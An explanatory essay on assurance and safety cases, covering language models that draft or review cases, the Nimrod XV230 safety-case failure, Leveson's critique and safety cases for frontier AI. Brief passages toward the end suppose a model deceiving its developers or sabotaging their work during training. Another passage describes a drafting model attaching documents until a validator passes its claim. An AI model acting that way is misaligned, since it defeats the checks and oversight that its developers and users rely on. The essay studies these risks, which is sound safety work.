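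The model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, ran locally so that confidential documents did not go to an outside service. It received one legal requirement and a short description of the product. It then searched the company's design documents, test reports and audit records, refined its searches, and wrote a tree of claims, arguments and evidence.

It produced 70 cases covering seven requirements. Of their 356 items of evidence, 307 (86%) cited a source. Ikhwantri and colleagues point out that this figure measures traceability, not whether the evidence is correct. They treat the other 49 items as signs of gaps in the company's documentation. Knowing about such gaps would be useful before an audit, though the search may also have missed existing documents.

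The researchers trained BERT, a small and older language model, on links from the generated cases to check whether evidence supported a claim, then tested it on an independent auditor's records. It was right 88% of the time, but the test had only 24 pairs of statements, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 97%. The product's owner, who co-wrote the paper, reviewed a sample of this version's answers and agreed with only 42% of them. That is a poor result for a tool meant to reassure engineers, although the owner could also answer "unsure", so the other 58% were not necessarily wrong.

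### Finding defeaters

*CoDefeater* (2024) describes an early method in which GPT-3.5 suggested defeaters for two case studies and people assessed them. The same year, Viger and colleagues published 171 machine-written defeaters for two industrial cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. One of the CERN defeaters was that the argument relied entirely on a single system to detect a loss of beam, a doubt that a good human reviewer might well have raised too.

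Two safety experts scored each defeater from 0 to 2 on how specifically it identified the flaw, its place in the argument and the reason for concern. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, found that the experts often disagreed. For the cruise control, they gave the same score for the reason on 42 of 75 defeaters (56%), compared with about 57% expected by chance given how often each expert used each score.

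Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program to imitate the experts, using the defeaters on which both had agreed. It scored an average of 0.84 out of 1. The program applies the same standard every time, while experts may not when they are tired. But it cannot show which expert was right about the disputed defeaters, which are the ones a team would most want help with.

A defeater can also be specific and reasonable but false. For example, a model might generate the objection that none of the call ranker's test calls came from children, and someone would have to check the records. If the model produced 100 such objections and each took ten minutes to check, checking them all would take about 17 hours. That would be worthwhile if one of them revealed that every test call came from the city. However, Rohlinger and colleagues cite a warning by Graydon (2025) that work of this kind often redefines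 defeaters as hazards or failures. A list of such defeaters might mostly repeat the hazard log and miss the flaws in the reasoning.

### Judging a finished case

Yu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash as reviewers. They converted four GSN cases into text and asked each model to apply the first four steps of the GSN standard's review, one at a time. They used three kinds of prompt and ran each five times, which produced 960 reviews. One of the researchers rated every review from 1 (best) to 5 on how informative, coherent and useful it was.

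DeepSeek-R1 had the best average, 1.95 (lower is better), when the prompt included step-by-step instructions and an example of a human review. GPT-4o had the worst, 3.59, when the prompt included neither. The models also marked the cases, and their marks agreed about as often as expected by chance, so a provider that wanted a better mark could try a different model.

Some of the objections were good. In the case for an infusion pump, DeepSeek-R1 correctly flagged the goal about drug overdose as unsupported. Gemini did the same but also wrongly flagged another goal with the same label, which did have evidence. All four models sometimes missed undeveloped goals and duplicate labels. Conventional software can find every such fault with a simple search, so there is little reason to use a language model for that part of a review.

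A better use of language models is to judge whether the premises are sufficient. DeepSeek-R1 raised a fair doubt about whether one set of operational logs could support two different claims about Baidu's Apollo driving software. But the models were given only the arguments, not the documents behind them, and wrongly flagged problems with those documents. A reviewer without the documents also cannot carry out the standard's fifth step, auditing the evidence.

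The ratings reflect how good the reviews seemed to one reader. Yu and colleagues had no agreed list of faults to compare the reviews with, so they could not measure what share of the faults the models found. Planting faults in a case, as the emergency service could do to test its human assessor, would provide such a list. Yu and colleagues also report that a critical review by Graydon and Lehman (2025) concluded that nobody can yet say definitively whether language models can do assurance work automatically.

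### Inferring compliance from the structure of a case

A program that could follow the links from evidence to a legal requirement might be able to infer compliance directly. *Explainable Compliance Detection with Multi-Hop Natural Language Inference on Assurance Case Structure* (Ikhwantri and Marijan, 2025) treats this as a problem of deciding whether one sentence in a pair follows from the other.

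The first test used real contracts under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and the program had to decide whether a clause complied with a given requirement. The best version scored 0.87 on a measure that penalises missed matches more than false ones, which equalled the best earlier method. But the non-matching training examples paired requirements with clauses about something else, so the program may have learned to recognise topics rather than compliance. It might therefore accept a clause that promises to report a data breach within a year, which is on the right topic but breaks the law.

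Few assurance cases are public, so for the second experiment the researchers had language models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Gemma, write cases for GDPR requirements. They trained smaller models on the cases for 15 requirements, then had them judge links between elements up to four steps apart in cases for requirements the models had not seen. The smaller models did worse as the distance grew, unless the researchers included the intermediate steps. People would probably have the same difficulty, since it is hard to judge whether a test report shows that the call ranker is "acceptably safe" without the goals in between.

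A language model wrote the links that this experiment counted as correct, so a high score shows that one model can predict another's arguments, which may be unsound. The inference also runs in the wrong direction, from the broader claim to its support. For the call ranker, this would mean testing whether the 1% error rate implies that the test calls were representative, when an assessor needs to know whether representative calls and good test results imply the 1% error rate. The Cyber Resilience Act trial, which Ikhwantri also worked on, corrected this.

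### Compliance by construction

Moghaddam (2026), in *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs*, proposes letting a language model draft arguments while a conventional program controls what enters the official record. The design covers individual decisions, such as who qualifies for a public benefit, as well as certification. For the call ranker, it would work like this:

1. The system organises the facts of the case, such as versions of the AI, tests and incidents, into a network of linked items.
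2. It searches approved sources for evidence that bears on the applicable rules.
3. A language model drafts part of the argument in a fixed format, in which every claim must cite evidence from the search.
4. The conventional program, called the validator, applies five checks.
5. If the draft passes, the system saves it with a record of its origin. If it fails, the system lists the broken rules, the model or a person repairs the draft, and the validator checks it again.

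| Check | What the validator requires | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Every claim cites evidence, or carries a label as an assumption that a person must approve. | The evidence may not support the claim. |
| Source | The evidence comes from an approved source. | An approved report may contain errors. |
| Rule coverage | Every sub-claim that the rules require is present. | The rules may omit something important. |
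| Consistency | No two claims directly conflict under the chosen rules. | The rules may not recognise a conflict. |
| Origin | The record identifies the model, prompt, search results and human edits. | A bad argument can have a perfect record. |

Suppose the model drafts this:

- G5 (goal): The recorded calls represent the calls that the service will receive.
  - Sn14 (solution): Locations of the test calls

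The list of locations exists, comes from an approved source and concerns the right calls, so the draft could pass all five checks. But the list shows that every test call came from the city, which is a reason to doubt the claim. The validator can confirm that the citation exists, but somebody has to read the list to notice this problem. Moghaddam acknowledges that linking a claim to evidence does not guarantee that the claim is correct. The paper's statement that unsupported claims will be kept out of the record is therefore true only if any claim with a citation counts as supported.

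Repeated repairs could make this problem worse. If the validator rejects a claim for lack of evidence, the model can attach another document, and after enough attempts one may pass. The service could limit this by sending a draft to an engineer after it fails validation twice.

Rule coverage is probably the most valuable of the five checks. The service could require every claim about an error rate to have sub-claims about representative calls, separate incidents, accurate labels and calls not used in training. The validator would then have rejected the first version of G3, which lacked three of these. People still have to write the rules, and Moghaddam concedes that rules simple enough for a machine to check may miss the nuances of a situation. The paper supports the design with reasoning and worked examples but does not test a deployed system, so it is unclear how often engineers would approve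 a bad draft because it had passed the checks.

### Should models write, review or do both?

A language model can write a clear and confident argument from poor evidence, which makes the weakness harder to see than in a badly written safety case. Another model may also miss it. In the wildfire trial, the product's owner gave one set of explanations an average of 1.9 out of 5 because the explanations did little to justify the answers, while a language model acting as judge gave the same set 3.3.

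The risk is greater if the same model writes and reviews the case, because it may make the same mistake about the evidence both times. Using another company's model for the review should help, though models trained on similar text may still make some of the same mistakes.

Despite these dangers, a model could help keep the case up to date when staff don't have time. After each retraining of the call ranker, it could list within minutes every claim in the diagram whose evidence concerns the old version. The service would still have to wait months for enough new critical calls, however, and this wait takes longer than the writing. A model that rewrote G3 before then would only attach new wording to old evidence, so the right automatic update would often be to mark a goal as undeveloped.

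The language models in these experiments all date from 2025 or earlier, and current models are far more capable. They would probably overlook fewer undeveloped goals and invent fewer elements, and they can read many of the supporting documents along with the argument. Their reviews may already be much better than the ones Yu and colleagues collected. But more capable models also write more persuasively, and they still cannot provide results for tests that have not been run.

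For now, the service would gain more from using a model to look for flaws in the case than to write it, because engineers could dismiss a false objection in a few minutes, while a false claim that reads well could stay in the case for years. The model should have access to the evidence and cite the document behind each objection. As in hazard analysis, the engineers should finish their own list of objections before seeing the model's. An engineer should then decide which of the model's objections stand.

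## How assurance cases have failed, and whether they improve safety

One false claim in the safety case for the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft, was that the risk of fire from a hot-air pipe was "Tolerable". On 2 September 2006, after Nimrod XV230 refuelled in mid-air over Afghanistan, a fire broke out in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach. All 14 people on board died. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate the wider causes, and published his report as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

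### The Nimrod safety case

The pipe could reach 400 degrees and ran through a bay next to a fuel tank. The bay had no fire suppression. Fuel probably overflowed during refuelling, collected in the bay and caught fire on the pipe. The danger had built up in stages as the manufacturer fitted the pipe in about 1969, extended the hot-air system in about 1979 and added permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

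The purpose of the safety case was to find such hazards before they killed anyone. It took almost four years, from April 2001 to March 2005, and cost over £400,000, according to a passage of the Review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. It presented the aircraft as safe. But the manufacturer had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and the pipe, Hazard H73, was both. The Review's executive summary, reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, blames three organisations:

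| Organisation | Role | What it did wrong |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems, the manufacturer | Analysed the hazards | Deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left unfinished |
| The defence ministry's Nimrod project team | Managed the work and completed the last phase | Did not read the reports carefully, then rated H73 "Tolerable" |
| QinetiQ, a defence technology company | Gave independent advice | Signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports |

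Much of this was a failure of honesty and diligence, which no notation can prevent. But a reader could have discovered the problem by counting the entries marked "Open". Tim Kelly warned in 2008 about GSN diagrams in which the claim "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" is supported only by a reference to the hazard log. The call ranker's case contains a similar claim, G8, that the service controls every other hazard in the log. If 16 of 40 entries were still open, G8 would be false, and an assessor who opened the log could find that out in a few minutes.

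The people involved also assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Even 30 years without a fire of this kind would not have ruled out, at 95% confidence, a rate of one every ten years. Only about 15 of those years came after the permanent refuelling equipment was fitted, so the relevant experience could not rule out one fire every five years. In November 2004, while work on the safety case continued, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, but nobody drew the right conclusion from this warning.

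Haddon-Cave (2017) called the result "paper safety" in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, and listed a dozen faults in military safety cases generally. Outside consultants, some of whom had never examined the aircraft, wrote long reports to justify their invoices. They gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked the process but not the substance. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base had no part in its safety case, and few knew it existed. The call ranker's provider would make a similar mistake if it wrote about dispatcher review without talking to a dispatcher.

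Haddon-Cave also warns that GSN can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, and that diagrams several yards long give "false comfort". He inaccurately describes the notation as a kind of fault-tree analysis meant to prove a system "fault free", when a GSN case should claim only acceptable safety. His warning about self-fulfilling prophecy still applies to an author who decides on the answer first and draws the logic afterwards.

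Work of this kind can be worse than useless. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative Blindness*, describe organisations that put great effort into safety activities while their beliefs about safety become less accurate. The activities hide problems because everyone assumes that somebody has looked for them.

Critics often cite the Nimrod against safety cases in general. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* uses it to illustrate a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it so. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases, which he called "invaluable" when used properly. He recommended making them shorter and writing them in-house, with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment.

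### Leveson's argument

Nancy Leveson of MIT, who helped develop the hazard analysis method STPA, makes a more fundamental objection. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe, and she thinks that this aim is itself the problem. Her reasoning is roughly as follows:

1. A safety case requires its author to show that the system is safe.
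2. Because of confirmation bias, an author with this task looks mainly for favourable evidence.
3. It is nearly always possible to find some evidence that a system is safe, even if the system is dangerous.
4. A convincing safety case is therefore poor evidence of safety, and engineers should try to show that the system is unsafe.

Many people, including some who write safety cases, accept the premise about confirmation bias. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research showing that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a case free of this bias. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* describes building a case as motivated reasoning, which overconfidence and groupthink are also likely to affect. A biased author of the call ranker's case could simply cite the 98% agreement with clinicians.

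Real safety arguments contain bad reasoning. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) lists common fallacies, based partly on a survey of real cases, including circular reasoning and the omission of key evidence. A system can be safe even if the argument for its safety is fallacious, but the argument gives readers less reason to believe it is safe than the author thinks.

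In a 2020 white paper, summarised in *Nancy's White Papers*, Leveson also criticises the effort that people put into assuring a system after they have finished designing it. By then, a serious flaw may be too expensive to fix, which gives the engineers who discover it another reason to argue that it doesn't matter.

The weak point in her argument is the final step. A team asked to show that the call ranker is unsafe would rightly start with the override records, in which dispatchers caught only 12 of the AI's 48 errors, and with callers who have a strong accent, for whom there are too few test calls. But if the team failed to show that the ranker is dangerous, that would be good news only if it had searched thoroughly. A ranker that misranked 2% of critical calls, twice the limit, would still have a 36% chance of making no errors in a test of 50 such calls. Somebody would therefore have to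 argue that the search was thorough enough, which is again an argument for safety, with the same temptation to be generous.

### Replies from the safety-case industries

The fullest reply is Peter Wilkinson's *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* (2014). Wilkinson worked on Britain's offshore safety-case regime after Piper Alpha and was the main designer of Australia's offshore regulator, so he knows these regimes well but also has a stake in their reputation. He accepts that confirmation bias is a danger but says this is why British and Australian regulators challenge each case rigorously. He adds that prescriptive rules have the same difficulty with evidence, because they in effect promise that anyone who follows them will be safe.

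Wilkinson's answer about regulators depends on how well they do their work. QinetiQ was supposed to challenge the Nimrod case but did not read the reports. Under the EU AI Act, no outside assessor has to examine the call ranker before release, so a provider that wrote an assurance case could rely on Wilkinson's defence only if the emergency service appointed an assessor.

Wilkinson also thinks that Leveson relies too heavily on the Nimrod safety case, which he regards as a seriously flawed model, and on a comparison with American nuclear submarines. Detailed rules can work for that fleet because a single organisation runs it and it has only a few classes of vessel. Oil platforms differ in design and belong to many companies. The same is true of AI systems, which also change faster than platforms do.

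Others reply that Leveson is criticising bad safety cases. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) argues that a good one also asks why the system may be unsafe. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group includes a paper on avoiding bias in its guidance, and several methods now require authors to record defeaters. Both sides want engineers to look for ways a system may be unsafe, but they still disagree about whether people who are also trying to get it approved can do this properly.

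Leveson seems right that they often can't. The practical answer is to assign the search to people who do not benefit from a favourable result, and to require the author to respond to what they find. This keeps the positive argument, which is needed before anyone can reasonably decide to use the system, without relying on the author's willingness to look for problems.

### Why "risk cases" did not replace safety cases

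Haddon-Cave wanted the Ministry of Defence to rename safety cases "Risk Cases", so that people would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. He defined a Risk Case as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP." ALARP means "as low as reasonably practicable", the usual British standard for deciding when a risk needs no further reduction.

The ministry reviewed risk cases and rejected them, according to Feakins and colleagues, who do not give its reasons. Current guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence still treats the safety case as good practice. So does the Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual on safety cases for military aircraft, which explains that the approach makes operators responsible for identifying and managing the risks of their own activity. Haddon-Cave had wanted much the same emphasis, so the ministry could accept part of his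 criticism without renaming the safety case.

The rejection has little bearing on Leveson's proposal, because Haddon-Cave's risk case is still a favourable argument. Its author has to confirm that the risks are low enough, and confirmation bias could affect that claim as easily as a claim of safety.

Researchers working on advanced AI use "risk case" to mean something closer to what Leveson wants. Joshua Clymer and colleagues (2024) suggest that a separate team should write a risk case arguing that the AI is dangerous, and that reviewers should read it alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the ministry has rejected risk cases and that their inventor meant them to replace safety cases. They are right about the history, but the objection is weak because Clymer and colleagues use the term for a different idea.

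### Do safety cases reduce accidents?

Accident figures have not settled whether safety cases improve safety. Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had "much higher accident rates". Wilkinson replied that she gave no source and that published North Sea data do not support her. But the data he cited begin in the late 1990s, several years after Britain introduced offshore safety cases, so they cannot show what difference the cases made.

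Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, writes that major accidents recurred in the North Sea until safety cases became compulsory, and then stopped. This suggests that safety cases helped, but chance could account for some of the improvement. If major accidents happened at random once every ten years on average, a 20-year period would have about a 14% chance of passing without one. Britain also moved offshore safety to a different regulator after Piper Alpha, and companies had just seen what a disaster could cost them. Nobody can tell from the North Sea alone which of these changes mattered.

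A controlled study of whether safety cases prevent disasters would be almost impossible. Suppose one installation in 1,000 has a disaster each year and safety cases halve that rate. Researchers would need about 47,000 installation-years with safety cases, and the same number without, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 300 installations in each group, the study would take more than 150 years.

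Researchers have therefore mostly asked people what they think. A 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which Wilkinson quotes at length, covers the "perceived" benefits and disadvantages of the British regime. It found good support for the view that safety cases improve the identification and control of hazards. Some companies had never thought about their operations in such a structured way. Views on whether the regime improved safety culture were mixed, though generally positive, and some companies doubted that it was worth the money. The gain in identifying hazards may have come from the hazard analysis the regime required, in which case the companies might have got much of it without writing an argument.

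A NASA-funded report by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017), drew on more than 50 published sources and interviews with nearly a dozen practitioners. It groups the claimed benefits under seven headings and gives the evidence for and against each. The report is useful on how assurance cases might help, but practitioners who have spent years writing them are not neutral judges of whether they help. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), which also sought experts' views, lists the main published criticisms as poor guidance on writing effective arguments, confirmation bias, dependence on the regulatory culture and inadequate treatment of uncertainty.

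None of these studies shows that assurance cases lead to fewer accidents. Habli and colleagues point out that effectiveness is an open question for most other safety activities too. This is a fair reply to a critic who would replace safety cases with another unproven method, but it is less reassuring to an emergency service deciding whether to spend money on a case or on more dispatchers.

The service's question would be easier to study than the oil industry's, because misranked calls are far more common than explosions. Suppose 20 services plan to buy similar rankers, and researchers choose ten at random to require a full assurance case and have an assessor examine it before the ranker handles its first call. If the other ten each fail to catch 36 misranked critical calls in a year, researchers could probably detect a one-fifth reduction in the first group within that year, as long as the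 services were otherwise much alike. The trial would measure errors, not deaths, and would need more services if they differed widely, but it would provide better evidence than another survey of opinions.

### The GPT-5 system card, read as an argument

Developers of general-purpose AI usually publish system cards, which describe a model's tests, risks and safeguards. A card contains many safety claims but does not have to connect them in an argument. In *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct the argument in the 60-page card that OpenAI published for GPT-5 in August 2025.

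Two of the researchers listed every statement about what the system could or could not do, or about a threat that OpenAI had reduced. They then worked out what requirement each statement seemed intended to meet, and settled the final lists with a third expert. They found 74 claims and 22 implicit requirements. The claims were distributed very unevenly:

| Reconstructed requirement | Claims | Gap in the evidence |
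|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 has little or no chemical or biological capability. | 29 | Half of the evidence concerns safeguards. |
| OpenAI studies users' emotional dependency and distress. | 3 | The card describes an intention to do research, with no results. |
| GPT-5 supports many languages. | 1 | There is only one item of evidence. |
| GPT-5 is fair. | 1 | The card does not define fairness. |

The number of claims is a poor measure of strength, because one good test can be worth more than 29 vague statements. The fairness example is weak for a better reason. Khuu and colleagues draw it in a notation similar to GSN, and in GSN it would come to this:

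- Goal: GPT-5 is fair.
  - Solution: Result on the BBQ benchmark

BBQ is a set of questions that tests for social bias. A good score might support a claim about bias in answering questions of that type, in the culture the questions come from. It doesn't show that the system is fair, just as an override button doesn't show that dispatchers catch errors. A reader could easily miss this gap in a 60-page document, but it is obvious in a diagram.

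The diagram for chemical and biological risks is also unbalanced. The card discusses the two together, but the biological branch has three strategies of its own for assessing whether GPT-5 would help someone cause harm, while the chemical branch has one threshold assessment and otherwise relies on the safeguards. If the safeguards failed, the chemical claim would lose most of its support.

Nine of the 22 requirements compare GPT-5 with earlier models. For example, GPT-5 must deceive users less often and resist attacks at least as well. Meeting all nine would show progress but, as with other comparative arguments, would not show whether the earlier models were safe.

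The reconstruction also has faults. One requirement is that GPT-5 should "maximize its self-improvement capabilities" within a defined scope, although OpenAI tracks that ability as a potential danger. The requirement about chemical and biological capability may also be wrong, since safeguards limit what users can obtain from a model and do not make the model less capable. OpenAI may have meant to show only that its safeguards were good enough. These mistakes are partly due to OpenAI not stating its requirements in the card, which left readers to guess them.

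OpenAI did not present the card as a safety case, and it may have unpublished evidence. Khuu and colleagues studied one card in depth, so their counts do not apply to other developers. However, they report that an earlier look at cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave consistent results. They also found that most of the requirements concern the finished system. Only two, both about training data, clearly apply before the system is finished.

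### Do safety cases for frontier models start too late?

Feakins and colleagues make a similar complaint about safety cases for frontier models. They say these cases mostly argue that a finished model is safe to release because the developer tested it and found nothing seriously wrong. They contrast this with aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development rather than because they did not crash in tests. They argue that a proper safety case would start with the hazards and record how the developer dealt with them, from the choice of training data to the model's retirement.

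Clymer and colleagues concentrate on catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage. Feakins and colleagues also find the treatment of hazards inconsistent. They ask whether a model with the wrong goals becomes a hazard only when it could do that much harm, and who decides. In ordinary safety engineering, the wrong goal would go into the hazard log at once, and engineers would assess the severity of its consequences separately.

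The researchers whom Feakins and colleagues criticise do consider more than testing at release. Clymer and colleagues focus on deployment decisions but say that developers could adapt their framework to decide whether to continue training. Marie Buhl and colleagues (2024) briefly discuss keeping a case up to date throughout a system's life, and acknowledge that it is still unclear what safety cases for frontier AI would look like. Benjamin Hilton and colleagues (2025), at Britain's AI Security Institute, cover risk assessment and steps during development, and propose a separate safety case for the first stage of training. Feakins and colleagues think that these discussions are not detailed enough and that separate cases would hide how one stage affects another.

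A narrow scope is defensible when somebody has to decide whether to release a particular model next week. It is harder to defend for the hazards that worry these researchers most. A model that might deceive its developers or sabotage their work could do so during training or testing, so a case that began at release would come too late. The release decision matters more for a hazard such as help with weapons, which depends on outsiders having access. But a developer that had considered this hazard earlier could have removed dangerous material from the training data, which is expensive to do once the model exists.

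Feakins and colleagues offer only a sketch of an alternative. Their GSN diagram has the top goal that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", supported by arguments about two hazards, deceptive behaviour and help with weapons of mass destruction. They say these are two of many possible hazards, so the diagram cannot establish such an absolute goal. Its evidence comes from published research on various methods, not from tests of one system. The diagram does show where evidence from training, release and later monitoring would go, as they intended.

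Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that developers should write safety cases at all. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks the format is bad for people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Leveson made a similar objection. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good case does collect evidence about risk throughout development, which is much the same answer that defenders of the older safety cases gave Leveson.

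Their own argument rests on experience in other industries. If frontier developers borrow the name but not the methods, they say, past use of safety cases gives no reason to expect safety cases to work for AI. This is right, but the effects of safety cases in those industries have been poorly measured, so copying the methods faithfully would not guarantee safer models. The case for copying hazard analysis is strongest, because the Vectra review found good support for it as a benefit of safety cases, and Leveson, the best-known critic of safety cases, wants engineers to do more of it.
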